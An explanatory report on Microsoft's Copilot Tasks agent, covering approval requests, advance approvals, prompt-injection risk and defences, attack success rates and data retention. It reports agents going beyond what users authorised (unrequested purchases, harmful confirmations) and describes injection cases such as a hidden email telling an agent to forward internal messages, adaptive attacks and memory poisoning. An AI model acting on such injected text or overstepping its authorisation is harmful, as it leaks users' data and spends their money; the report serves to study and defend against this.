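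The best models have passed that mark. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 scored 86.0% on 1 August 2026, with at most 100 steps per task and no accessibility tree, according to Yutori's *OSWorld-Verified Leaderboard*. The top system on the full leaderboard, Intelligence-Indeed Agent, reached 90.2%.

A successor, OSWorld 2.0, leaves more room for improvement. Its testers report a partial score, which gives credit for the completed parts of a task. They sometimes also report a strict score, which AnotherWrapper's *OSWorld 2.0 (Strict)* defines as counting a task only if the agent passes every checkpoint. The table combines results from OpenAI, Yutori's *OSWorld 2.0 Leaderboard*, and Steel, which runs a leaderboard of AI agents.

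| System | Partial score | Strict score | Conditions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5.1 (Anthropic) | 77.9% | 41.7% | Up to 500 steps; modified tasks and grading |
| Sai (Simular) | 73.0% | 28.25% | $15.70 per task |
| GPT-6 Astra (OpenAI) | 72.6% | not given | Offline tasks only; about 40 minutes per task |
| GPT-5.6 Sol (OpenAI) | 65.7% | not given | About 75 minutes per task |
| GPT-5.5 (OpenAI) | 46.7% | not given | Up to 150 steps |

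The conditions vary too much for an exact ranking, and part of the rise from GPT-5.5 to the newer systems may come from longer runs and changed tasks. The figures date from September 2026 or earlier, so the newest models may do better.

The strict score is the better guide for bookings, because a reservation for the right restaurant, time and number of people but the wrong day would earn most of the partial credit and still be useless. The best strict score in the table is below 50%, even though the same model has a partial score of nearly 78%.

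Forty minutes is tolerable for a background task, but too long for booking a restaurant's last table on a Friday evening. At $15.70 a task, an agent would cost more than many of Microsoft's example chores are worth to the user.

None of these scores measures Copilot Tasks, whose underlying model Microsoft hasn't named. OSWorld also differs from the advertised chores. Its desktop tasks don't test whether an agent can get past a shop that tries to block it, and OpenAI left out all online tasks when it tested GPT-6 Astra. But reserving a table is probably much simpler than a typical task in OSWorld 2.0. An agent using one of these models could plausibly complete most simple bookings on sites that allow agents, but the model behind Copilot Tasks at its February launch was probably weaker.

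### Hands-on tests

Nobody seems to have published a systematic test of Copilot Tasks that counts how many of a fixed set of jobs the agent finishes. Before the launch, TestingCatalog had a good impression of the agent's slides and web reports, but it didn't measure how reliably the agent used websites.

The closest evidence is a test of Copilot Cowork in futurework.blog's *Copilot Cowork browser use* (2026). The blogger asked Cowork to build a new AI agent in Agent Builder, a Microsoft web application with many screens and settings. In one attempt, Cowork succeeded and chose the correct data sources, using fewer than 1,000 credits. It failed in some other attempts, including one where it couldn't find the right data source. The blogger noted that the user can take control at that point and finish the job, but thought that learning to use Agent Builder would be cheaper and faster.

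In one person's trial, Cowork both completed and failed the same job, which shows why a single demonstration is weak evidence. A trial that small, of a different product, can't provide a success rate for Copilot Tasks. A proper test would have to repeat each booking many times and record how often the user had to step in.

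## When Copilot Tasks must ask before acting

Before a step such as paying for a booking, Copilot either makes an approval request, which is a pause to ask the user to permit a specific action, or hands the browser back so the user can do the step. Microsoft lists five kinds of action that call for one or the other. The last column adds an everyday example of each.

| Kind of action | Cases Microsoft names | Illustration |
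|---|---|---|
| Payments | Completing a purchase, submitting payment | Paying for tonight's pizza |
| Sending personal information to outside websites | Names, addresses, phone numbers | Giving a restaurant a phone number to hold a table |
| Actions involving other people | Emails and messages | Asking a car dealer for a test drive |
| Account changes | Deleting files, changing cloud storage or account settings, cancelling subscriptions | Cancelling a streaming service nobody watches |
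| Sensitive submissions | Health-related submissions, government documents, security-related changes | Sending a clinic its new-patient form |

One job can involve several of these actions. Booking a flat viewing, for example, may involve sending the user's phone number to a website and messaging a letting agent. The list may be incomplete, since Microsoft introduces it with "these include".

Copilot may hand over the browser when a website needs a person to complete a purchase or booking, but Microsoft doesn't say which kinds of action usually lead to a handover and which to an approval request. The difference matters because users see the checkout page when they type in a card number themselves, but may have seen only Copilot's description of it when they tap "approve". *Securing Computer-Use Agents* (2026) argues that designers should explicitly assign a kind of oversight to each of payments,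 deletions and outside messages, though it need not be the same for all three.

Microsoft's list of actions that need the user's approval doesn't include reading, and Copilot can apparently search a mailbox without asking each time once the user has authorised an email connector. It is less clear whether Copilot must ask before unsubscribing from mailing lists. The list includes "canceling subscriptions", but that probably means paid services, and Microsoft's launch example has Copilot unsubscribe from promotional mail "automatically".

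### Approvals given in advance

Microsoft says Copilot may ask for approvals when a user sets up a scheduled task, so that later runs need nobody present. This is hard to reconcile with the launch post, in which Microsoft described Tasks as "always giving you control of the final decision". The user does have that control when they need a plumber today, because Copilot finds one, reports the quote and waits for approval. With advance approval, the user agrees to a type of action before knowing the particular plumber, price or message. They can still pause or delete the task, but this prevents an unwanted run only if they do it beforehand.

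How much control users give up by approving actions in advance depends on the task. They give up almost none by approving a weekly email to themselves about Microsoft's share price, because the recipient and subject never change, but much more by approving messages to any dealer with a suitable car. Microsoft hasn't said how broad an advance approval can be, whether it expires, or whether Copilot asks again when circumstances change.

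Other companies handle permission differently. *How Agents Ask for Permission* (Michael and Roesner, 2026) examined five commercial agents and found no way to approve actions in advance in ChatGPT's chat mode, which requested permission for every action its permission settings covered. This leaves the final decision to the user, but it would make an overnight task impossible.

### The hotel that rebooks itself

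"Monitor hotel rates and auto-rebook when the price drops" is the launch example that is hardest to reconcile with the promise to ask before acting. If Copilot asks before each rebooking, the task isn't automatic, and the lower rate may be gone before the user replies. If it doesn't ask, the user's final decision was to set up the task weeks earlier.

Take a three-night booking for $600, with free cancellation until two days before arrival. During setup, the user could approve a particular hotel, the dates, the type of room, a maximum total price and a minimum saving, and insist that any new booking also be refundable. An approval that specific leaves Copilot little to decide. But a user in a hurry might agree only to "rebook if it gets cheaper", and several things could then go wrong:

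- **Price.** The advertised rate may leave out taxes or a resort fee, or rise between the search page and the checkout.
- **Dates.** The user may have moved the trip since setting up the task, or the cheaper rate may cover only two of the three nights.
- **Cancellation terms.** The new rate may be non-refundable, or the deadline for cancelling the old booking may have passed.

The cancellation terms can easily outweigh the saving. Suppose the new rate is $540 and non-refundable. If the user has a probability *p* of calling off the trip, the old $600 booking costs 600(1 − *p*) dollars on average, while the new one costs $540 either way. The new one is cheaper on average only if *p* is below 10%, but an agent that compares only the two prices would switch every time. If it switches after the free-cancellation deadline, the user could owe for both bookings, a total of $1,140.

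The order of the steps matters too. If Copilot cancels the old reservation before making the new one, someone else may take the last room. Booking first is safer, but leaves the user with two reservations if the cancellation fails.

Microsoft says Copilot doesn't store credit card numbers or passwords, so an unattended rebooking would need a card already saved with the booking site, or a rate that the guest pays on arrival. It would also need a login less than 30 days old, so for a trip three months away, the user would probably have to step in at some point.

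An agent can read more permission into a clear instruction than the user intended. Claude Code, Anthropic's agent for programmers, has an "auto mode" in which a separate AI model reviews risky actions in place of the user. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* reports that the reviewing model let through 17% of 52 real cases in which the agent had gone beyond what the user wanted. In most of the misses Anthropic examined, the model had identified the danger but wrongly treated something the user had said earlier as authorising the action. Copilot could make the same mistake by treating "rebook when the price drops" as consent to book a non-refundable room.

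### Microsoft's cautions and the user's responsibility

In its support article, Microsoft tells users to be especially careful with payments, account or file changes, and websites they don't recognise. The tasks it advertises involve all three. The hotel task involves a payment, the subscription task cancels accounts, and the search for a plumber will probably lead to an unfamiliar firm's website.

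Microsoft hasn't strictly contradicted itself, because it has issued a caution and not a ban. But users can't follow some of its advice when a task runs unattended. For example, Microsoft tells them to "always confirm details before completing a transaction", which someone who approved a rebooking a month in advance can't do.

Microsoft is firmer about decisions that affect other people. It says users should not use Tasks for "sensitive decisions that impact individuals", and mentions jobs, loans, insurance, housing and safety. The launch examples in which Tasks finds flats to rent, or finds job listings and tailors the user's CV to them, are presumably fine, because the user is the one looking for the home or the job. An employer who had Copilot reject applicants, or a landlord who had it rank tenants, would be doing what Microsoft warns against. A parent who asks Copilot to choose and book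 a babysitter is somewhere in between, since the choice affects both someone's work and a child's safety.

Barry asked who is responsible when Copilot Tasks gets things wrong. Microsoft says the user is, and that users must not use the product to avoid responsibility for a decision. It says much the same about Copilot Cowork.

This seems reasonable when someone has read and approved an accurate request, but less so when the request left out the cancellation terms or the user approved a whole class of actions in advance. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi, 2026) argues that the burden of oversight falls almost entirely on users. Companies tell them to check an agent's work but rarely give them the tools to do it well.

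### The case for asking

The simplest argument for approvals is that agents sometimes go ahead when they have good reason to stop. *SEAM* (2026) tested computer-use agents on tasks where a page they had to pass through contained a fact that made an action harmful to someone. Agents using DeepSeek's models always reached that page before deciding, yet they confirmed the harmful action in 39% to 87% of runs, depending on the setup. When the fact was in an email they didn't have to open, they rarely opened it and nearly always went ahead. A user may well know such a fact already, and an approval request gives them a chance to stop the action.

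People also seem to like being asked, as long as it isn't too often. In *When Should Users Check?*, Zhou, Roy and colleagues (2025) had 48 people supervise agents that made mistakes, once with a single check at the end and once with checks along the way. They used a mathematical model to place the extra checks where it predicted the greatest time savings. Of the participants, 39 preferred the extra checks, and tasks took 13.5% less time because people caught errors before the agent had built on them. But in an earlier interview, one participant said that if they had to check every step, "I'd rather do it myself".

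Whether Copilot Tasks asks for approval depends on the type of action it is about to take, so a purchase may need approval only once, at checkout. That is early enough to stop a bad payment but late for catching a wrong date, which the agent may have entered fifteen steps earlier.

### Whether people read the requests

Approval requests protect users only if users read them, and the evidence on that is fairly discouraging. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that users approve 97% of permission requests; the company's earlier figure was 93%. These rates alone prove little, because most of the commands are harmless and deserve approval.

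Anthropic's experiment is stronger evidence. The company hired 1,053 paid testers for what they thought was a coding study and replaced one permission request in each session with a clearly dangerous command. Only 143 of them, or 13.6%, refused it. The refusal rate was about 17% early in a session and about 5% after fifty or more requests. Auto mode blocked 89% of the same commands.

Anthropic had an interest in the outcome because it used these results to justify making auto mode the default. The testers had little at stake, since they weren't working on their own projects. Still, they missed more than four-fifths of the dangerous commands even before they had time to get tired, so fewer approval requests would help, but probably not enough.

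*Humans missed 1 in 3 threats approving AI agent commands* (Wauters, 2026) analysed 409,000 decisions from a browser game in which players approve or deny a coding agent's commands against the clock. About a third of the commands were threats. Players missed one in three of these threats, and 7% of players approved everything, even though they knew it was a test and knowing about the danger makes people more careful.

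Software practitioners in *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026) said they became less careful over time, clicked through familiar approval requests and sometimes skipped the review when they were in a hurry. Other users turn the requests off. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examined 290 reports of agents mishandling files and found that weaknesses in user review contributed to 105 of them. In 80 cases the user had allowed the agent to act without asking, and in 31 the request didn't explain what the command would do.

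All of this evidence comes from programming, where users may see dozens or hundreds of requests a day, often written as code. A Copilot user would see fewer, and "Pay $540 to this hotel?" is much easier to understand than a shell command. According to Anthropic, the same Claude Code users who approve nearly every command reject 39% of Claude's plans, which suggests that people consider requests carefully when they have something meaningful to judge.

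*Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (Yan, 2026) is the closest study to Copilot's situation. In it, 113 people from outside the software industry supervised a simulated assistant through a day of email, travel and shopping. Seven of the assistant's 18 actions went beyond what the user had asked for, such as buying a $25 airport lounge pass or reading bank transactions. One group had to approve each action. For a second group, an AI model allowed routine actions and passed the rest to the participant. A third group set rules beforehand, choosing "allow", "ask" or "never" for spending, sending, deleting and reading private information.

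The people who had to approve each action blocked 60% of the unrequested ones, compared with 54% for the group with the AI reviewer and only about 40% for the group with advance rules. Some of the approvals were probably sensible. In the first group, 88% let the assistant phone the airport to confirm a flight, which many travellers would welcome. Excluding that call, the group still approved about a third of the unrequested actions.

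The advance rules did badly because people approved two-thirds of the unrequested actions the assistant asked about, compared with 40% in the first group. Few unrequested actions ran automatically, since people chose "ask" for 114 of their 140 rules and "allow" for just ten. Yan's data can't show why the approval rates differed, partly because the groups didn't see the same selection of requests. The participants also had no real money at stake. Those with advance rules felt about as much in control as everyone else.

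"Ask" was by far the most popular rule, but it is the one an unattended scheduled task can't use. Copilot users may be more willing to approve a single hotel search than all future spending, but few people in Yan's study wanted to give blanket permission.

### Better requests

The wording of a permission request can make a large difference. *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues, 2026) studies actions that look harmless until one knows what came before. In one scenario, the user tells the agent to send an auditor only summary totals, but hidden instructions in a supplier's note lead it to copy the full invoice data into the file it will send. The agent then asks for permission to send "report.csv" to the auditor, and both the recipient and the file name look fine.

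Eighty volunteers made 12 decisions each, half of them about actions that broke the user's instructions. Each person saw one of four kinds of request.

| What the request showed | Unsafe actions approved | Legitimate actions approved | Median time |
|---|---|---|---|
| A short description | 55.0% | 91.7% | 16.3 s |
| The exact details of the action | 43.3% | 90.0% | 23.4 s |
| Those details, the user's instructions and a log of earlier steps | 32.5% | 87.5% | 38.6 s |
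| The same facts, arranged to show the consequence | 24.2% | 85.8% | 33.2 s |

With only 20 people per version, the difference between the last two rows could be chance. The overall pattern is clearer. With more information, people made fewer dangerous mistakes, but they took about twice as long and refused slightly more legitimate actions. For the hotel, a short request would be "Rebook for $540?" A better one would add that the new booking replaces a refundable room with one the user can't cancel. Microsoft hasn't published what a request in Tasks contains.

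More information can also create false confidence. Researchers from Microsoft and the University of Washington ran three studies, with twelve people in each, on how users check the work of Magentic-UI, an experimental Microsoft agent that operates a browser (Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues, 2026, *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight*). One participant, who was ordering a pizza and some side dishes, believed the agent's log when it listed three items added to the cart, but the cart contained two. A redesigned display later helped people find errors faster. It didn't make their final judgements meaningfully more accurate, and people who missed an error were more confident that the agent was right.

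A programmer watching an agent work may not need to approve every action, because they can interrupt it, but nobody is there to interrupt Copilot when it rebooks a hotel overnight. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) found that new Claude Code users let the agent run without manual approvals in about 20% of sessions, and very experienced users in more than 40%. The experienced users also interrupted it more often, in about 9% of turns instead of 5%. Anthropic concludes that good oversight means being able to step in when it matters.

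For actions the user can reverse, Yan suggests a delay in which the user can cancel, or a chance to undo the action afterwards. Copilot could book the cheaper room on a refundable rate, tell the user, and keep the old reservation for a day before cancelling it. The user would have time to object even if the price dropped while they were asleep, as long as both bookings could still be cancelled for free.

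## Hidden instructions and personal data

An approval request helps when Copilot misunderstands the user, but Copilot can also go wrong by following someone else's instructions. In a prompt injection, an attacker puts text in a web page, email or file, and an AI system that reads the text mistakes it for an instruction. Microsoft warns at the top of its support article on Tasks that Copilot may "be deceived by malicious hidden instructions".

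The problem comes from how language models take in information. When Copilot reviews a user's email at night, the model probably receives Microsoft's standing instructions, the user's request and the emails as one long sequence of text. The software can label each part, and developers train models to ignore commands in the emails. But the model still has to infer from the text which sentences to obey, and an attacker's email can mislead it. A screenshot can do the same, because the model reads the words in it.

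Anthropic's September 2026 system card for Claude Fable 5.1, a safety report published with the model, gives the example of an email with hidden instructions to forward the last month of internal messages. The user only wants the agent to summarize the inbox, but if the attack works, the agent also forwards the messages. The attacker can send the same email to a thousand inboxes, so they don't have to choose a victim.

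Instructions meant to redirect an agent already appear on real websites. In *BrowseSafe++*, Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2026) used three AI models to check pages that a working browser agent had read over the previous year. The models found that 58,036 of the pages contained such instructions. This count doesn't show how common the instructions are on the web, because an automated filter had already flagged most of the pages as suspicious.

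### Why errands increase the risk

An injected instruction can do little to a chatbot without tools except make it give a bad answer. The danger grows when a single agent reads text from strangers, has access to private data and can send information out. Browsing adds to the danger because, as Anthropic points out, any web page, advertisement or embedded document could contain an injected instruction.

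The risk from hidden instructions varies a lot among Microsoft's example tasks. The weekly email about Microsoft's share price uses public web pages and goes only to the user, so an attacker could make the summary wrong but would have little to steal. The Friday flat search is riskier. Anyone can post a listing, and the agent needs the user's name and phone number to book a viewing. The nightly email review combines all the risks because anyone with the user's address can send the agent text, the agent can read the mailbox, and it may follow unsubscribe links to outside websites.

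A user could make the flat search safer by running it without access to email. This may be awkward, because users link an email connector to Copilot as a whole, not to one task. Microsoft says Copilot gets information from connected services "only as needed to perform a task", but it doesn't describe a way to limit a connector to particular tasks. Someone who runs both the email review and the flat search would have to unlink the mailbox every Friday to keep email out of the search.

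Hidden text may change what an assistant remembers about its user, which can make an attack last longer. Microsoft found more than 50 prompts from 31 companies that tried to change an assistant's memory this way. If Tasks saved a false preference for one car dealer, for example, it could favour that dealer in every later search, even after the original page had disappeared. Microsoft says it has built protections against this into Copilot.

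### Does "monitor the task closely" fit background work?

The safeguards that Microsoft describes for Tasks are site restrictions, approval requests and the user's ability to watch a task and stop it.

Blocking websites helps with obviously dangerous ones, but strangers can also hide instructions in reviews, forum posts and listings on reputable sites. Approvals are probably the stronger protection, because a hijacked agent should still have to ask before it sends an email or pays someone. However, approvals only work if the software recognises what an action will do and the user notices when something is wrong, which was hard with the harmless-looking "report.csv" request that Hossain and colleagues tested. If the user approved a kind of action during setup, the agent may not ask again.

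To guard against prompt injection, Microsoft tells users to "monitor the task closely" and to pause or cancel it if Copilot goes to unexpected sites, makes unfamiliar approval requests or tries to do something they didn't intend. These are sensible warning signs for someone who is watching the task as it runs.

The advice is impractical for most of the tasks Microsoft advertises. If a booking takes the agent forty minutes, watching it takes longer than making the booking by hand. Nobody will watch a car search that runs all day or an email review that runs while they sleep. Users can read the task's history in the morning, but by then the agent may have sent the message. PromptArmor, a security firm that tested Copilot Cowork, similarly argues that scheduled tasks make injection more dangerous because they run without oversight.

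Close monitoring is still worthwhile for the first few runs of a new task, when the user is also checking for ordinary mistakes. If the task then runs unattended, its protection against injected instructions depends on Microsoft's safeguards and on how well the model resists them.

### How often injections succeed

Nobody seems to have published an injection rate for Copilot Tasks. The figures below come from other agents, but they give some idea of how much the risk varies with the model, the safeguards and the attacker's persistence.

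Three weeks before Microsoft launched Tasks, Anthropic published results of attacks on Claude Opus 4.6 as it operated a graphical interface. Without safeguards, a single attempt succeeded 17.8% of the time, according to VentureBeat. Within 200 attempts, attackers succeeded in 78.6% of cases without safeguards and 57.1% with them. If each attempt had an independent 17.8% chance of success, attackers would have reached 98% within 20 attempts, so the model must have resisted much better in some situations than in others.

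By September the rate was far lower. Anthropic tested Fable 5.1 in 14 computer-use scenarios, with 200 attacks in each by Shade, an automated tool from the security company Gray Swan that improves its attacks through practice. Two of the 2,800 attacks succeeded, or 0.07%. The February percentages match 11 and 8 scenarios out of 14, so Anthropic may have used the same set, though the attacker could have changed since.

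Anthropic also ran a browser test with ten attempts in each of 110 environments, using attacks it had developed against an older model, Claude Opus 4.7. Against Fable 5.1, 29 of the 1,100 attempts (2.6%) succeeded with safeguards off, and none succeeded with auto mode on. In this test, auto mode checked both incoming content and outgoing actions, and an attack had to get past both checks. Zero successes in 110 environments is very good, but the true rate could still be as high as about 3% of environments.

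Of the 29 successes, 21 came after a separate safety filter had passed the job to an older Claude model. A product that switches between models can therefore be less secure than its best model. This could matter for Tasks, whose models Microsoft hasn't named.

*Domain-Conditioned Safety in Frontier Computer-Using Agents* (Saban, 2026) also reports strong resistance in browsers. None of 140 hand-written attacks on Claude Sonnet 4.6 and GPT-5.4 succeeded in multi-step web tasks, which puts the likely upper limit on the success rate at 2.6%. But the same models, working as coding agents, followed hand-written injections in up to 100% of cases. Saban concludes that developers have trained their models mainly against attacks in browsers. Copilot Tasks also reads files and email, so good browser results would cover only part of what it does.

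Fixed attacks are also easier to resist than attacks that adapt. Chen and colleagues tested seven models on 1,024 tasks, starting with unmodified injections from real websites. When an injection failed, other AI models used the agent's response to revise the text, for up to 64 attempts in all. The table gives the results for four of the seven models.

| Model | Original injection succeeded | Succeeded within 64 attempts | Within 64 attempts, where the goal was to change something |
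|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 2.05% | 30.66% | 7.90% |
| GPT-5.5 | 0.49% | 65.23% | 28.52% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 2.93% | 92.87% | 83.51% |
| Kimi K2 | 0.59% | 95.41% | 91.41% |

GPT-5.5 resisted the original injections best of the four models, but revised ones succeeded against it about twice as often as against Sonnet 5. The last column covers goals that require changing the state of an application. The other goals only involved influencing the agent's answer, which was easier with every model. That can still hurt a Copilot user. For example, the agent can wrongly recommend an attacker's plumbing firm without needing approval, and the user may then approve the booking.

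Real attackers usually have fewer chances than these researchers did. Anthropic calls its own tests "deliberately permissive", because an outsider doesn't know the target's exact setup and risks detection with each attempt. But attackers can email many people at once. At a success rate of 0.07%, a million emails would affect 700 agents if every recipient used one. Anthropic regarded even a 1% success rate for attacks on its browser agent as a meaningful risk, according to PYMNTS's *Anthropic Pushes Back as Hackers Press AI Weak Spots*.

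Good test results can also go out of date quickly. The Decoder suggested that Claude Opus 5 might have solved prompt injection in browsers, after attacks failed in all 129 of Anthropic's test scenarios. It also reported that attackers given 15 attempts succeeded against Opus 5 in 2.0% of cases on a broader Gray Swan benchmark. By September, Gray Swan had added new attacks and scenarios, and Opus 5's figure was 4.8%. On that version, the attack success rate was 1.0% for Fable 5.1 and between 24% and 53% for most models from other companies.

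OpenAI says GPT-6 Astra is "significantly more robust" to prompt injection than GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI has also called injection an open challenge for agent security and, according to The Decoder, thinks the problem may never be fully solved. Developers have made progress during 2026, but users can't tell how much of it has reached Copilot Tasks.

### Microsoft's research on defences

Microsoft has written more about defending AI systems in general than about defending Tasks. Microsoft (2025) describes several layers of protection. A hardened system prompt contains standing instructions written to make the model harder to mislead. Spotlighting sets outside text apart so that the model can distinguish it from the user's request. Microsoft also uses Prompt Shields, a tool for detecting injected instructions.

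Detection is useful, but a detector can wrongly flag harmless pages, which often contain legitimate instructions such as "click here to continue". GPT-6 Astra, the most accurate general model that Chen and colleagues tested as a detector, wrongly flagged about 14% of harmless pages in HTML form. Their own small, specialised detector flagged 1.35%. If a task involves 30 harmless pages, and errors on different pages are independent, the chance of at least one false alarm is about a third even with the specialised detector (1 − 0.9865^30), and about 99% with GPT-6 Astra. An agent that stopped at every alarm would often fail to finish an overnight job.

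A model may also follow an injection while doing another task, even if it can detect that injection when asked only to look for one. In 74% of the cases where a model followed an injection, the same model had flagged that page as an attack in a separate test.

In *Stop prompt injection from hijacking your agent* (2026), Microsoft says most agents depend on a defensive system prompt or a hand-made list of permitted actions, and that neither gives a guarantee. Its alternative is FIDES, which it added in May 2026 to Agent Framework, its toolkit for developers. FIDES labels every piece of content as trusted or untrusted, and as public or private. The labels stay with the content as the agent passes it from one tool to another.

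In the forwarded-messages example, the attacker's email would be untrusted and the user's other messages would be private. A rule could prevent the agent from sending private content to a new address once it had read something untrusted. Ordinary software would enforce the rule, so it would work even if the model followed the injected instructions.

Many useful tasks look similar to an attack. To reply to a car dealer, an agent has to read a stranger's message and send back something about the user, such as when they are free for a test drive. A strict rule against combining these two steps would block the reply. A looser rule would require the user's approval, which they can't give while asleep. Microsoft would have to decide which combinations to allow in each kind of task.

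Microsoft doesn't say whether Tasks uses Spotlighting, Prompt Shields or FIDES. Its support article refers only to "safeguards designed to help reduce these risks". In January, Ars Technica's *A single click mounted a covert, multistage attack against Copilot* (2026) reported that Microsoft had fixed a security flaw in the consumer assistant that exposed users' personal data.

### What Microsoft keeps from a task

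Copilot collects a lot of information during a task, even when nobody attacks the agent. The table summarises the rules in Microsoft's support article.

| Data | What Microsoft keeps | How long | What the user can do |
|---|---|---|---|
| Task history | The user's prompts and Copilot's responses | No period given | Delete the task |
| Screenshots | Pages the agent used in its browser | "A limited time" | No separate control described |
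| Cookies | Encrypted sign-in cookies, if the user allows them | Up to 30 days | Delete them or turn them off |
| Task memory | Preferences, important dates and similar notes | No period given | Delete it or turn it off |
| Connector data | No independent copy, according to Microsoft | Not applicable | Unlink the service |

Copilot takes no screenshots while the user controls the browser, but once the user hands it back, new screenshots "may include information you entered on the screen". If a user takes over to fill in a booking form with an address, a date of birth and a card number, then returns control with the form still open, the next screenshot could show all of it. Websites normally hide passwords behind dots, but they often leave other details visible.

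Microsoft doesn't explain how this fits with its statement that Copilot doesn't store passwords, card numbers, bank details or government ID numbers. It may remove these details from the pictures, or only mean that Copilot doesn't save them for later use. Until Microsoft clarifies this, it is safer for users to submit the form and move to another page before handing back the browser, or to finish the job themselves.

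Microsoft says it keeps screenshots from Copilot Tasks for "a limited time", whereas it doesn't store images from Copilot Vision, which lets users show Copilot their screen or camera, after the session ends. Microsoft may need to keep Tasks screenshots for longer so that it can investigate if something goes wrong, but it could say how many days it keeps them.

Copilot doesn't keep its own copy of a connected mailbox, but it does save its responses. If the morning report quotes an email from the user's doctor, the quotation presumably stays in the task history after the user unlinks the mailbox. Unlinking a service stops future access, so a user who wants the old information gone should also delete the task and check whether Copilot saved anything from it as memory.

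Microsoft advises people not to give Tasks confidential or sensitive data that they wouldn't want it to use, such as data that might reveal someone's race, religion, sexual orientation or health. The advice is hard to follow when Tasks is connected to an email account, because almost any mailbox contains a medical appointment or a message from a church. Users must decide what to share, but few people know everything in ten years of their email.

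### Human review and training

Microsoft says it uses automated and human review on some Tasks interactions, for safety and to improve the product. It keeps task logs, screenshots and outputs for "limited periods" for purposes that include safety and troubleshooting. It doesn't say what share of tasks its reviewers examine, whether they see screenshots, or whether it removes names first. The support article doesn't describe a way to opt out of review.

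Microsoft says it doesn't use Tasks screenshots for training. People who sign in to Copilot can control whether Microsoft uses their activity to train its generative AI models. Opting out doesn't appear to stop Microsoft's staff from reviewing tasks, or to stop the company from using the data to fix bugs, prevent abuse and improve performance.

According to Microsoft's general privacy page for Copilot, the company keeps uploaded files for up to 18 months and then deletes them automatically, though users can delete them sooner. This probably covers a CV uploaded for a job search. The page doesn't mention the tailored versions that Tasks creates from the CV, and the only guide to how long Microsoft keeps those is the phrase "limited periods".

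## Access, usage limits and the move to a single Copilot app

In February 2026, Microsoft promised a "broad launch" of Copilot Tasks, but it doesn't seem to have held one. It widened the preview in the United States by May and began merging its consumer and workplace Copilot apps in August. It doesn't appear to have announced the end of Tasks, but anyone looking for it in December 2026 will probably not find it under that name.

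### From the waitlist to a US preview

Microsoft was admitting people from its waitlist, and at least one ordinary subscriber had access by about the start of May. In *Microsoft Copilot Tasks Preview limit*, Ali (2026) wrote on 24 May that Tasks had worked for about a week before a usage limit blocked it for more than two weeks.

The same thread has the only dated evidence that the preview had opened across the US. Microsoft's support forum posts an AI-written answer within seconds of each question, and the answer to Ali quoted Microsoft as saying Tasks was "currently available in preview in the US". An AI-written answer is a weak source, but this quotation is probably genuine because the rest of the quotation matches, word for word, a note in Microsoft's support article on Tasks, which names no country. Microsoft doesn't seem to have said when the US preview began.

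It is also unclear which plans officially included Tasks. The AI answer linked the quotation to Microsoft 365 Premium, a subscription that combines the Office apps with extra Copilot features. But Ali and another user who complained that week were both paying for the cheaper Microsoft 365 Personal plan, so Personal subscribers could evidently use Tasks to some extent.

### The limits that didn't reset

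Three people complained on the forum within five days that they had reached a weekly limit on Tasks and never got their access back.

Ali waited two weeks and still couldn't open Tasks on any device, although the rest of Copilot worked. Two days later, Cen reported the same problem in *Surface pro 11 using Copilot Task reach weekly limit and never refresh* (2026) and said that buying a Personal subscription hadn't helped. On 29 May, Noss wrote in *Copilot weekly task limit not resetting* (2026) that Copilot had displayed a "check back Friday" message two weeks earlier. Noss had also tried Microsoft's support chat, where a specialist joined, said nothing and closed the case.

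The moderators, who work for Microsoft as external staff, gave conflicting explanations. Vikki-T told Ali and Noss that Tasks was still in preview, so limits could appear early and might not reset on time. Thomas4-N told Cen that the cause was probably the subscription and not a bug, saying that Tasks belonged to Premium and Cen had hit the cap for free users. Ali had the same plan as Cen but got Vikki-T's explanation.

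Thomas4-N may have been right that Personal subscribers got only a small allowance, but that doesn't explain why Copilot would display a message to check back on Friday if the allowance was never going to renew. A fault in Microsoft's usage counter fits the reports better, and it could have affected people on any plan. The moderators couldn't check because they have no access to users' accounts, and no fix appears in any of the three threads.

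Three complaints are too few to show how common the problem was, but they show that Tasks had a weekly limit in May. This helps answer a question about some older figures.

### What the 25 agent tasks and 10 Actions covered

Microsoft launched Premium on 1 October 2025 (Microsoft, 2025), nearly five months before Tasks. Premium's monthly caps of 25 "tasks" for agents and 10 for Actions sound relevant, and the AI answer to Cen treated them as the limits for Copilot Tasks.

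Office Watch's *Microsoft 365 Premium* reproduces the limits and shows that Analyst, Researcher and Deep Research shared the 25 agent tasks. The technology site Chipp.in gives the same breakdown. Each "task" was therefore a research report or a data analysis, and an everyday chore such as ordering a pizza wouldn't have counted.

The 10 Actions are a more plausible match, because the consumer version of Copilot Actions was the closest predecessor of Tasks. But neither site's copy of the limits mentions Tasks. Both caps were also monthly, whereas the users in May reached a weekly one. Microsoft probably gave Tasks a separate limit and didn't publish its size.

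The AI answers don't settle this. Ali received one that described the limit as "tasks per month" without giving a number. Cen received one stating that Personal subscribers had no access to agents at all, although Chipp.in's copy lists 15 Deep Research tasks for them.

### The merger of the apps

Until August, Microsoft had a consumer Copilot app and a separate Microsoft 365 Copilot app, which people could use with a work or personal account. On 18 August it began moving consumers to a single updated app. The mobile and web versions came first, with Windows and Mac due to follow in mid-September, according to TechRepublic's *Microsoft Merges Copilot Apps as Features Disappear Starting Aug. 18* (2026).

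Microsoft explained the consequences for users on a support page.

| What the user had | What happened to it |
|---|---|
| Chats and images | Moved to the updated app |
| Files shared with Copilot or made by it | Moved to OneDrive |
| Group Chat | Became one-to-one chats with Copilot, without the other people's prompts and images |
| Podcasts | Retired; users had to download any they wanted to keep |
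| Deep Research | Retired for consumers; Premium subscribers could use Researcher |
| Copilot Tasks | Not mentioned |

The Next Web's *Microsoft is killing its AI mascot, ten months after building it* (2026) reported that group conversations would not transfer at all. Microsoft's page contradicts this, although people who wanted to keep other participants' pictures had to download them.

Personal and work data stay separate in the merged app. Users can sign in with both a personal and a work account and switch between them, but a task running on the personal account doesn't get access to the work mailbox.

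The move to OneDrive probably included documents that Tasks had created, such as a study plan or a tailored CV. These would presumably take up space in the user's storage until the user deleted them.

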